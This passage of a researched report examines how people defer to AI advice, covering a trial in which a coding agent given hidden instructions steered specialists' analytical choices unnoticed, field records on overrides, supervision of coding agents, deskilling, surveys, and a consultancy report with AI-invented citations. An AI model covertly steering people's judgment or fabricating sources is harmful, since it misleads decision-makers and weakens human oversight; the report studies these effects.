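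Herdagdelen and colleagues tested this assumption with the 50 specialists in cause and effect mentioned earlier. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the specialists spent about an hour with Claude Code, which was running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to estimate an advisory programme's effect on the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to extend or end the programme.

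Four choices came up along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

- whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs
- whether to compare farms by adjusting for differences in their levels or by how much each group changed over time
- whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme
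- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more

The coin flip for each choice set the agent's preference through instructions that the participant couldn't see. A fifth coin flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had to leave the data unaltered and drop any preference that the data clearly contradicted.

The researchers registered four effects to estimate:

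| Effect of the agent's random preference | Size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| On which option participants chose in the four analytical choices | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| On which policy they recommended | 17 points | 0.069 |
| On recommending a policy that conflicted with their own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| On abandoning a side they had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The 72-point effect and the 86% result are the same finding. Participants chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when it didn't, a difference of 72 points.

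KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. Many participants may not have had a view yet, which may partly explain why they followed the agent. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they changed sides 60% of the time, so these analysts were not relying on the agent only when they had no view of their own.

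The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. The difference was 17 percentage points, which is about four people with roughly 25 in each randomly assigned group, and it wasn't statistically significant. There is also no clear evidence that the agent could get people to recommend a policy that went against their own results.

It may not have needed to, because the earlier choices helped determine those results. The agent's four random preferences on the analytical choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was unplanned and covered 50 people, so the finding needs repeating, but the mechanism is plausible. An analyst who measures yield per hectare and counts every farm may get a different estimate from one who measures yield against costs and counts only enrolled farms,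 and each will then recommend what their estimate supports.

In their accounts, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent, so few accounts would have alerted a manager to its influence. Some 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences. Participants who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

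The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started, which left room to adjust it after seeing early results. That can't explain an effect this large, because even if those 17 had followed the agent on every choice, the other 33 would still have followed it about 79% of the time. The late registration matters more for the uncertain results, where a small change in the analysis could move a p-value across the significance threshold.

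A bigger weakness is that the researchers told the agent to take sides. An ordinary agent might present both options more evenly, though it would not be neutral either. An agent run without these instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The trial also used a single task with invented data, in a field new to the participants. Farming specialists might have held firmer views about how to measure a farm's success.

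All 50 participants had an agent, so the trial doesn't show whether agents make analyses better or worse. Comparing the work of analysts who choose to use agents with the work of those who don't wouldn't show this either. More skilled analysts might adopt agents sooner, and their work would then have fewer serious flaws for reasons unrelated to the AI.

### Why nobody can score over-reliance here

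Neither option in the farm analysis was wrong, so the analysis can't be used to measure over-reliance, the correction rate c or the false-override rate d. Participants never received a wrong recommendation to accept or correct, and those who rejected the agent's option chose another defensible one.

Random assignment solves part of this problem by showing that the agent influenced an analyst's choice of yield per hectare, even though the company can't tell whether that choice was right. Because the 86% measures the agent's influence and not any harm, it can't be used in the formula for the team's error rate. It also doesn't mean that these analysts would accept 86% of an agent's mistakes.

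Letting an agent break a tie may do no harm in a single decision, but it can when a company counts on several people to think independently. Suppose the company asks five analysts to assess the same programme and all five recommend extending it. If each used an agent that favours the same option in nine runs out of ten, the company has little more than one opinion. If the assumption behind that opinion proves wrong, all five reports will contain the same mistake.

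A firm could use the same design to measure its software's influence on decisions it can't audit. When the software rates two suppliers as equally good, the firm could list them in random order and count how often the director picks the first. If that happens much more than half the time, the order is influencing the choice. The firm could then decide which choices need an independent view and have someone make them without seeing the list.

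### Whether expertise protects people from deferring

Experience did make recruiters behave differently. Dell'Acqua compared those who agreed that they had considerable recruiting experience with those who didn't. The figures below again add each AI's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

| AI the recruiter had | Right decisions, less experienced | Right decisions, more experienced |
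|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| 75% accurate | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| 85% accurate | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| Always right | 86.7% | 84.1% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that experienced recruiters thought more independently, which helped them with the worst AI and hurt them with the perfect one. The results point in that direction, but the differences are small and the groups are smaller than in the main comparison. With the AI that was 85% accurate, experienced recruiters benefited less than inexperienced ones but still made more correct decisions.

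Similarly, in the pathology trial, experts who had more experience or were more confident in their own unaided estimates relied less on the AI. That doesn't mean they were better at telling right advice from wrong. The national security professionals in Logg's research also gave advice little weight, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. If experience mainly makes people more willing to override the AI, it helps only when the AI is weak.

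Other kinds of expertise seem to have the opposite effect. The Greek teachers were less likely to correct a harsh AI score if they were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Familiarity with AI may teach people that it is usually right, which helps until it makes a mistake. However, the researchers couldn't assign age or degrees at random, and these traits often go together.

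Being skilled at a task doesn't guarantee that people will use an aid well either. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six is a very small sample, and if the researchers chose these readers for their high scores without the aid, some of the drop may be because those scores were partly luck.

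In another set of experiments, doctors judged a treatment after an AI had classified patients by how sensitive they were to it. In one experiment, patients recovered at the same rate with and without the treatment, but the doctors didn't notice. Aranzazu Viñas, who led the research, described the results to DHInsights. They closely matched those of an earlier study with members of the public. Medical training doesn't appear to have helped the doctors spot the AI's errors, though the experiment gave them little chance to use their knowledge of real diseases.

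Some evidence does favour experts. In Anthropic's research on Claude Code, people who knew their subject succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Knowing how to program mattered less. Those users chose their own tasks, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a trial. But it suggests that expertise helps when it lets someone see that an answer is wrong, as when a clerk knows that a supplier closed its warehouse last month. The farm analysts knew statistics well but hardly knew farming, which may be why they found the agent's case for one measure of yield good enough.

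Expertise may also make influence harder to detect. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties after seeing asking prices that researchers had altered. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet they followed the altered prices as closely as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it and said they had based their valuations on the property and the neighbourhood. A company that asks its most experienced staff whether they defer to the software may likewise get sincere but unreliable answers.

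## Records from deployed systems

Experts' own accounts are a poor guide to how much software influences them, so a company might look instead at what its staff decided and how those decisions turned out. Such records can cover thousands of employees doing their usual work, with real money at stake. But they are hard to interpret, because a company often sees only the outcome of the option it chose. If a recruiter rejects an applicant whom the software recommended, nobody finds out how well that applicant would have done the job, and a lender never learns whether a borrower it turned away would have repaid. Some decisions can still be checked afterwards. If a company rejects an invoice, for example, an auditor can establish whether it owed the money.

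Staff also tend to override the software on unusual cases. In the earlier example, the software got 94% of routine invoices right, and the clerk got 90% of unusual ones right. The software would have got 54% of those unusual invoices right, so the clerk improved the results, but a manager who compared only the first two figures might conclude that the clerk was making things worse. To judge an override, the manager needs to estimate what would have happened in the same case without it. Researchers have found several ways to do this.

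### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Another company supplied an online questionnaire and an algorithm that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they preferred. After the firms adopted the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

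The researchers judged a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. The typical worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training, so early departures were expensive. The firms introduced the test on different dates at different locations, which let the researchers compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

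Hoffman and colleagues counted how often each manager hired someone with a worse rating ahead of someone with a better one. Suppose ten applicants rated green and five rated yellow, the worse rating, apply for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. That makes seven exceptions, because the yellow was hired ahead of seven greens. Hiring four yellows would have produced 40 exceptions, the most possible, so this manager's exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5%. The average in the firms was 22%.

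Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but the estimated gain was only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

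This comparison doesn't show how the passed-over applicants would have done. A manager might have chosen yellows because that month's greens were unusually weak. To check, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. The passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. When managers chose reds, the passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

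These gaps are smaller than the usual gaps between the ratings. Among all workers who had left, greens had stayed 11% longer than yellows, and yellows 20% longer than reds. So managers may have known something useful about the people they made exceptions for, but not enough to justify hiring them first. Hiring reds seems to have been the worst kind of exception.

The comparison still leaves out applicants the firms never hired, who may have been worse than those who got a second chance. The records also omit job offers, so if every green applicant declined and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would show an exception that the manager never chose to make. The main result held when the researchers used only months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, when such false exceptions were less likely.

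The researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, based on output per hour for 62,427 workers. The data therefore don't suggest that these managers accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

The managers in this study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their exceptions had gone wrong. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' judgment may be more useful in hiring for complex jobs. The test was a scored questionnaire, much simpler than current AI, so the study is better evidence about how managers use their discretion than about how good today's recommendations are.

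### Overrides that a retailer ignored at random

A company can get a more direct answer by ignoring some overrides at random. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha did this with a US car parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020). The retailer's software recommended removing poorly performing products from particular stores, and its merchants rejected more than half of the recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

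This design deals with both difficulties. The retailer could see what happened when it kept a product the merchant wanted to keep, and what happened when it followed the software instead. Stores were randomly assigned to one or the other, so the cases were similar.

The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for new products. New products have no sales history for software to learn from, but merchants can ask suppliers how a part is selling. Suppliers often know early because they also sell to car dealerships, which handle replacements while a car is under warranty. The overall result was negative because the vast majority of the parts were older.

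A merchant's private information can also be unreliable, for example when it comes from a supplier who says a new part will sell well but also wants shelf space for it. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* warns that other people's competing interests can undermine the benefit of human judgment. It suggests contracts that align those interests, such as consignment, where the supplier gets paid only for what sells.

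A later trial at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with using the software alone. These merchants changed the sales forecasts fed into the stocking algorithm, whereas the merchants in the earlier trial vetoed its final recommendations. Changing the forecast lets merchants add what they know about demand, while the algorithm still calculates what each store should stock. This may explain the better result, but the trials differed in other ways, and neither compared the two methods directly.

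In their *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”*, the researchers show when changing a forecast makes it more accurate. Let ε be the software's error and η the merchant's change. The variance of the new error is:

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η)

The merchant's changes add variance of their own. They reduce the total variance only if they tend to go in the opposite direction to the software's errors, so that the covariance is negative, and if that covariance is larger in magnitude than half of var(η). Cutting a forecast of 100 sales by 15 helps if the true number will be 80, but creates an error if the forecast was already right. The merchant's information therefore has to be good enough to outweigh the noise that comes with acting on it, just as a clerk's corrections have to outweigh the right answers the clerk makes wrong.

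These merchants passed the test because their changes reduced the variance by about 1,768 overall. The changes added about 2,361, but twice the covariance of about −2,065 removed 4,130.

The trial covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Merchants' changes to the forecasts clearly raised profit only on the 30% of products with the highest gross margins, which accounted for 91% of the company's total margin on all those in the trial. On some of the cheaper products, the changes lowered profit. Yet among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of the low-margin ones, almost the same share as for the high-margin ones (82%).

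The published figures imply that if merchants had reviewed only the top 30%, the company's gain would have been about 7% larger, and the merchants would have had far fewer forecasts to review. The company could have chosen which forecasts to send them without knowing in advance which were wrong, because it already knew each product's margin.

This result also changes how to read the pooled records of demand forecasts, in which Fildes and colleagues found that planners' changes improved accuracy for just over half of products. That figure counts every product equally, whether it is a cheap gasket or the company's most profitable part. Kesavan and colleagues also warn that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily increase profit.

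Other companies could copy the method of ignoring overrides at random, but only where a mistake would cost little. For example, when clerks in an accounts office override the software on invoices under $50, the office could follow the software anyway in a random tenth of cases. It shouldn't overrule a clerk who has stopped a $20,000 payment because the invoice might be fake.

### Support staff who followed suggestions more or less closely

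In customer support, a company can observe the outcome of each conversation whether or not the employee followed the software's advice. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model, suggested replies and linked to relevant documents. Staff could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

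The researchers estimated that the assistant increased the number of chats staff resolved per hour by 15%. The company gave people access at different times, mainly over the autumn and winter of 2020, so the researchers could compare each person's change with the change among colleagues who didn't yet have access. Simply comparing staff who had the assistant with those who never got it would have exaggerated the benefit. Staff with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour, nearly 50% more than the 1.7 resolved by those who never got it, but they had already been resolving 2.0 an hour before it arrived.

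Most of that gain came from speed. The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter, and staff handled more chats at once. The share of problems resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction didn't noticeably change. The study therefore shows that the assistant saved time without an obvious drop in quality, but not that it prevented mistakes.

Staff who followed the suggestions more closely gained more, but this doesn't show that following them caused the gain, because nobody assigned staff to follow more or fewer. Someone whose customers ask common questions will receive better suggestions, accept more of them and finish sooner. The researchers also couldn't calculate c, the share of wrong suggestions that staff corrected, because they had no record of which suggestions were right.

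Less skilled workers resolved about 30% more problems an hour. The most skilled workers gained little speed and the quality of their conversations fell slightly, yet they followed the suggestions more over time. This is the study's closest evidence of over-reliance, since these workers would probably have written slightly better replies alone. Their reliance could also harm the assistant, which learned from the chats of top performers. If they increasingly repeat its suggestions, later versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from.

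### A fault that produced wrong risk scores

Unlike the earlier records, those from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, happen to show how staff respond to a recommendation that is wrong because of a known fault. The hotline's call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 using government records. The tool marked an investigation as mandatory for the highest-risk cases, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close those cases without one.

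The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the family's real history, so workers had seen wrong scores for some cases. Most of the scores they saw were still equal or close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with what workers had seen and done up to December 2017.

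Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked only because of a wrong score. They were better at noticing risk that the tool had missed. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others.

Outcomes after the investigations support the workers' judgment. In that same range of scores, more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low went on to receive services from social workers, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Nobody knows how many of the families the county never investigated needed help.

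This is the clearest field case of staff catching a machine's errors, but it is only partly reassuring. Workers overrode 43% of the mandatory marks that shouldn't have been there, compared with 34% of all mandatory marks, and went along with the other 57% of the wrong ones. The researchers also define a wrong score as one that differs from what the model should have calculated, so the case doesn't show how workers handle scores that are calculated correctly but predict badly. Workers also had good reasons to depart from some correct scores, because they had to consider more than risk.

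The pattern also doesn't prove that anyone noticed a mistake. Workers who ignored the tool and judged each case from the call and the records would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. The county's workers didn't ignore it entirely, since they investigated 71% of the highest-risk cases after the tool was introduced, compared with 58% before. But among those cases, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made so little difference, the rise in investigations is hard to explain. Perhaps having the tool made workers examine everyone's records more carefully.

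The fault was also relatively easy to work around. The tool treated some families as having no history, but workers could read that history in the same records. They also had the phone call, which the tool never used. Similarly, if a database fault made accounting software treat a supplier as new, a clerk could still see ten years of the supplier's bills. Workers would have much more trouble with a score based on records that were themselves wrong.

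These workers had learned to make the decision before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired afterwards would do as well. The researchers also point out that the tool showed only a score. A list of the facts behind the score might have exposed the zeros, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

Staff elsewhere don't always catch the same kind of error. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but more often followed mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The Greek teachers, however, let more harsh mistakes stand when they thought an AI had made them. A company can't assume that its staff will catch the kind of error that would harm it most.

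### How people supervise an AI agent as they gain experience

A person's c and d can also change over months of use. Some of the largest records of this come from coding agents, which log each time a user approves a step or stops the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed such logs from late 2025 and early 2026 for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

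Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. People with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the agent's work between one instruction and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

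The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% doesn't show whether experienced users catch more mistakes in total or fewer. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so they rarely need to interrupt. Users who stop approving each step would have to interrupt more often just to catch the same number of mistakes. Many interruptions also had little to do with mistakes. Users gave missing context or corrections in 32% of them, and in 17% they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

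The experienced users may also have been different from the start. Anyone who has completed 750 sessions evidently likes the product, and people who trusted it less may have left before then. Researchers would need to follow the same users over time to show that experience changed their habits.

In other logs, users objected much more often after the work was finished than during it. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected real conversations with coding agents, found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, usually by asking for a correction. So these users weren't passively accepting what they got. But as with an office's override rate, the count doesn't measure how many objections were right or how many mistakes nobody objected to.

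The earlier finding that people who know their subject recover better from an agent's errors comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which examined about 400,000 sessions. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Experts also delegated more. Each of their instructions set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. So experts may be able to check fewer steps and still supervise well.

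However, an AI model rated both the users' expertise and their sessions' success by reading the same conversations. It rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

The equivalent change for a clerk would be to stop approving each payment and instead watch the software make them. This is riskier with payments than with most code, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took for business customers and other developers were irreversible. A company that pays a forged invoice may never get the money back, so catching a bad payment afterwards is a poor substitute for stopping it.

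People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. When developers' own agents used Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. Still, a company most concerned about serious mistakes would usually want more supervision on complex tasks than on simple ones.

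### When people lose the skill to check

Someone who has stopped checking can start again, as long as they still know how to do the job. Losing the skill is more serious, because it lowers both the person's accuracy when working alone and the correction rate c. If a clerk judges every invoice independently of the software, c equals the clerk's own accuracy, so when that accuracy falls from 85% to 78%, c also falls to 78%, however careful the clerk is. In practice c will usually be lower, because few clerks check every invoice.

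The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The study covered only examinations done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before they had become used to the AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

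The study compared two periods and was not a randomized trial, so differences in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully out of habit. The result is the same for patients examined without AI, but the cause matters to the hospital because a reminder might restore attention, while lost skill would take practice to recover.

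By contrast, the support staff in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues seem to have learned from their AI assistant. When a technical fault took it offline, they still worked faster than they had before they got it. The gain was largest among those who had used it most and followed its suggestions most closely.

The two tools gave people different kinds of practice. The assistant showed staff, many of them new to the job, what a good reply looked like, and they still had to conduct the conversation. The colonoscopy software pointed out where to look, so experienced doctors had less need to search the image themselves. Invoice software could have either effect. A new clerk might learn to recognize forged bills from the ones it flags, while a clerk with ten years' experience might get out of the habit of comparing bank details.

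A company may not notice the loss while its software is working well. Suppose a clerk starts with c at 0.30 and d, the share of right recommendations they spoil, at 0.02. After two years of mostly accepting recommendations, c has fallen to 0.10, d to 0.01 and the clerk's accuracy alone from 85% to 78%. These are the errors per 1,000 invoices:

| Situation | Before the skill fades | After the skill fades |
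|---|---|---|
| Clerk reviews software that is 92% accurate | 74 | 81 |
| Clerk reviews software whose accuracy has dropped to 78% | 170 | 206 |
| Software is offline and the clerk works alone | 150 | 220 |

In normal conditions, the clerks' loss of skill adds seven errors per thousand, few enough for an audit to miss. It adds 36 per thousand when the software gets worse and 70 when the software stops working. The company can't fix this quickly by telling clerks to check more carefully, because they are no longer as good at checking.

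### Why short trials miss these changes

Most trials end before people could change through repeated use of the advice. For example, the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's trial read 44 applications, fewer than many recruiters read in a day. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change as they use it.

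Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of an AI into parts that a trial could measure separately. The immediate effect is the change when someone uses the AI for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between a long-term user and a first-time user when both have the AI. The global effect is the sum of these two, which is the difference between people who have always had the AI and people who never have. The skilling effect is the difference between the same two groups when neither has the AI, so it shows whether using the AI has made people better or worse at working alone.

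The clerk in the table is 85% accurate before ever using the software. On the first day with it, accuracy rises to 92.6%, an immediate effect of 7.6 points. After two years, accuracy has fallen to 91.9%, so the habituation effect is −0.7 points and the global effect is 6.9 points. Without the software, the clerk is only 78% accurate at that point, a skilling effect of −7 points.

A short trial would measure the 7.6 points and miss the rest. A longer trial can be even more misleading if each clerk sees recommendations on some invoices but not others. Once the clerk's skill has faded, the results would be 91.9% with recommendations and 78% without them, an apparent gain of 13.9 points. That is twice the true benefit, and part of it appears only because the software has made the clerk worse.

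To avoid this, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the AI throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. This separates the four effects, but it can need more people than a simple comparison to measure the overall benefit as precisely. They also assume that the AI stays the same during the trial, but most companies update their software every few months. An update can change which mistakes remain, so c might fall even if the clerks are no less skilled.

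A company can run a smaller version of this test by hiding the recommendation on a random sample of low-value invoices each month and having an auditor check the clerks' answers. A steady fall in accuracy would suggest that the clerks' skill or attention is fading, as long as the invoices haven't become harder. The company needs to start checking samples before it introduces the software, so that it has a record of how well clerks did the job without it. The sample also gives clerks some practice deciding without help, although nobody has established how much they need to keep the skill.

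## Surveys and incident reports

Few companies have randomly ignored some of their staff's overrides or audited the AI recommendations their staff accepted, so people who argue about AI at work often cite surveys, in which workers describe their own habits, or news reports about someone who approved an AI's mistake. The correction rate c and the false-override rate d can't be estimated from either source, but both offer evidence about why people don't check AI recommendations.

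### What workers report about checking

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, including 32,352 people in work. The University of Melbourne researchers ran the study independently, with some funding from the consultancy KPMG.

One survey question was how often people had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work. The widely quoted result is that 66% had done so, which combines 24% who answered "rarely" with 42% who answered somewhere between "sometimes" and "very often". The 66% therefore includes people who once left something trivial unchecked as well as people who never check AI output.

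Skipping a check makes no difference when the output is right. A second question comes closer to measuring harm. In response, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, though 25% said this happened rarely. The survey didn't measure how many mistakes the same people would have made without AI. The answers also mostly concern chatbots. Among employees who used AI, 73% used general tools such as ChatGPT, and only 18% used a system built or adapted for their employer, which is the kind an invoice clerk would have.

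People who trusted AI more at work reported engaging with it less critically, and people under more strain reported using it more carelessly. The correlation between strain and careless use is 0.31, so differences in strain account for about a tenth of the variation in careless use.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked about specific tasks rather than general habits. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, recruited 319 people online who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with it and were asked, for each one, whether they had thought critically, yes or no. They said yes for 59% of the tasks.

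For each task, participants also rated, from 1 to 5, "How confident are you in the ability of GenAI to do this task?" Each extra point was associated with a drop of 0.69 in the log-odds of reporting critical thinking, which roughly halves the odds. For example, a 59% chance of reporting critical thinking would fall to about 42% with one more point of confidence.

People who were more confident in their ability to do the task tended to think more critically, as did people who were more confident in their ability to judge the AI's output, but both links were weaker. Akgun and Toker (2026) conclude from these results in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* that whether confidence is protective or risky depends on what the person is confident about.

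Lee and colleagues make no causal claim, and their main result need not mean that people defer too much. People may be confident in the AI on easy tasks, where it is usually right and checking would waste time. Under the effort model, people should check less on such tasks. The researchers did not know which outputs were wrong, so they could not show that confidence leads people to accept errors.

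The written answers are more useful because participants explained why they had not thought critically. Of the 319 participants, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 said they lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little time left to think about the result. Another 58 described difficulty inspecting the output, for example because they didn't know the subject. Eleven said checking wasn't their job, including someone who wrote marketing text and left verification to another part of the team. A firm would need a different remedy for each reason, and telling people to be more careful would address few of them.

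### The poll in which 97% started from human judgment

A poll published in August 2026 seems to contradict all this. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 97% of US workers rely on human judgment first when they make a decision at work. The pollster, Resume Now, sells an AI résumé builder. It surveyed 1,006 employed adults in June (Human Resources Director, *No AI takeover*, 2026).

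When asked about their "default first step", 74% of respondents chose their own judgment, 23% chose coworkers or managers, and 3% chose AI tools or automated systems. The AI share rose to 7% for urgent, high-stakes decisions. If a coworker and an AI gave conflicting answers, 72% said they would follow the coworker.

Many of these people may have had no AI to consult. In answer to another question, a quarter said they didn't use AI at work, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that only 44% of employed US adults use it for work.

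People who start with their own judgment may still defer to the AI in their final decision. The film-question participants who lost two thirds of their right answers could have started with their own judgment, found that they weren't sure, and then asked the AI. A clerk who sees a recommendation as soon as the invoice opens doesn't choose a first step. That clerk might approve the payment because the software is usually right, and sincerely describe this as using their own judgment.

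Six months earlier, the same company had published much less reassuring results. Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report* surveyed 1,012 employed adults in December 2025. 40% said they reviewed AI output every time, 25% reviewed it most of the time, 17% reviewed it only when something seemed off, and 18% usually trusted it as it was. The last two groups make up the 35% in the report's headline. It isn't clear who answered, since only 40% of the sample said they had used AI for work. The two polls are still compatible, because a worker can rely on human judgment for decisions in general and also send out an AI-written summary unread.

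### Why people are poor witnesses of their own deference

People who accept a wrong recommendation usually don't know it was wrong, since they would probably have rejected it if they had. To answer a survey question about how often they over-rely on AI, they would therefore have to count mistakes they didn't notice. They can report that they skipped a check, but they don't know what it would have found.

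People may also fail to notice the AI's influence even when they think hard about a decision, like the analysts who felt that the agent's recommendation was more their own. A persuasive argument shapes how a person sees the case, and afterwards they remember the argument but not its source.

Memory also distorts survey answers. A clerk who approves 200 invoices in a day and queries two will remember the two, because each took a phone call, and will describe those calls when asked about their work.

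Few people like to admit that they approve things unread, so Gillespie and colleagues warn that their figures may understate careless use, even though the survey was anonymous. Survey answers can also make people seem more careless than they were. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it, so a person who checked quickly and well might have reported no critical thinking.

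People's confidence in their own vigilance is also unreliable. In another Resume Now poll, reported in Trade and Industry Development's *Survey*, 74% of workers thought they could spot AI-generated content, but 48% got it wrong. Recognizing AI text is a different skill from catching an AI's mistakes, but workers who overestimate their ability to recognize AI text may well do the same with catching mistakes.

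### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Incident reports avoid this problem because someone other than the reviewer found the mistake. In December 2024, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. It cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025).

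Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, found around 20 errors in the Deloitte report, according to ESG Post's *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI-generated errors in report*. The corrected version disclosed that its authors had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI system. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect but, Newsday reports, did not respond when asked whether AI had generated the errors.

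A reviewer could have looked up each reference. A journalist's enquiry, released by the department (DEWR), lists one suspect work with its author, title, publisher, year and page numbers, so anyone could have searched the publisher's catalogue for it in a minute or two. Even if the report had 200 references, checking them at two minutes each would have taken less than seven hours, on a contract worth A$440,000.

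It is less clear why nobody checked the references. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A senior reviewer reading for the argument may not have stopped at an invented footnote, because it looks just like a real one. Several people work on a long report, and each may have assumed that someone else had checked the references, as the marketing writer in Lee's survey did. Both explanations are guesses. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor quoted by CFO Dive, thinks firms should review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it.

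The department didn't catch the errors before publication either. Rudge had an advantage over both organizations because he knew the field well enough to be surprised that the report cited a particular book by a colleague. A clerk uses the same kind of knowledge to notice that a supplier has never billed from the address on an invoice.

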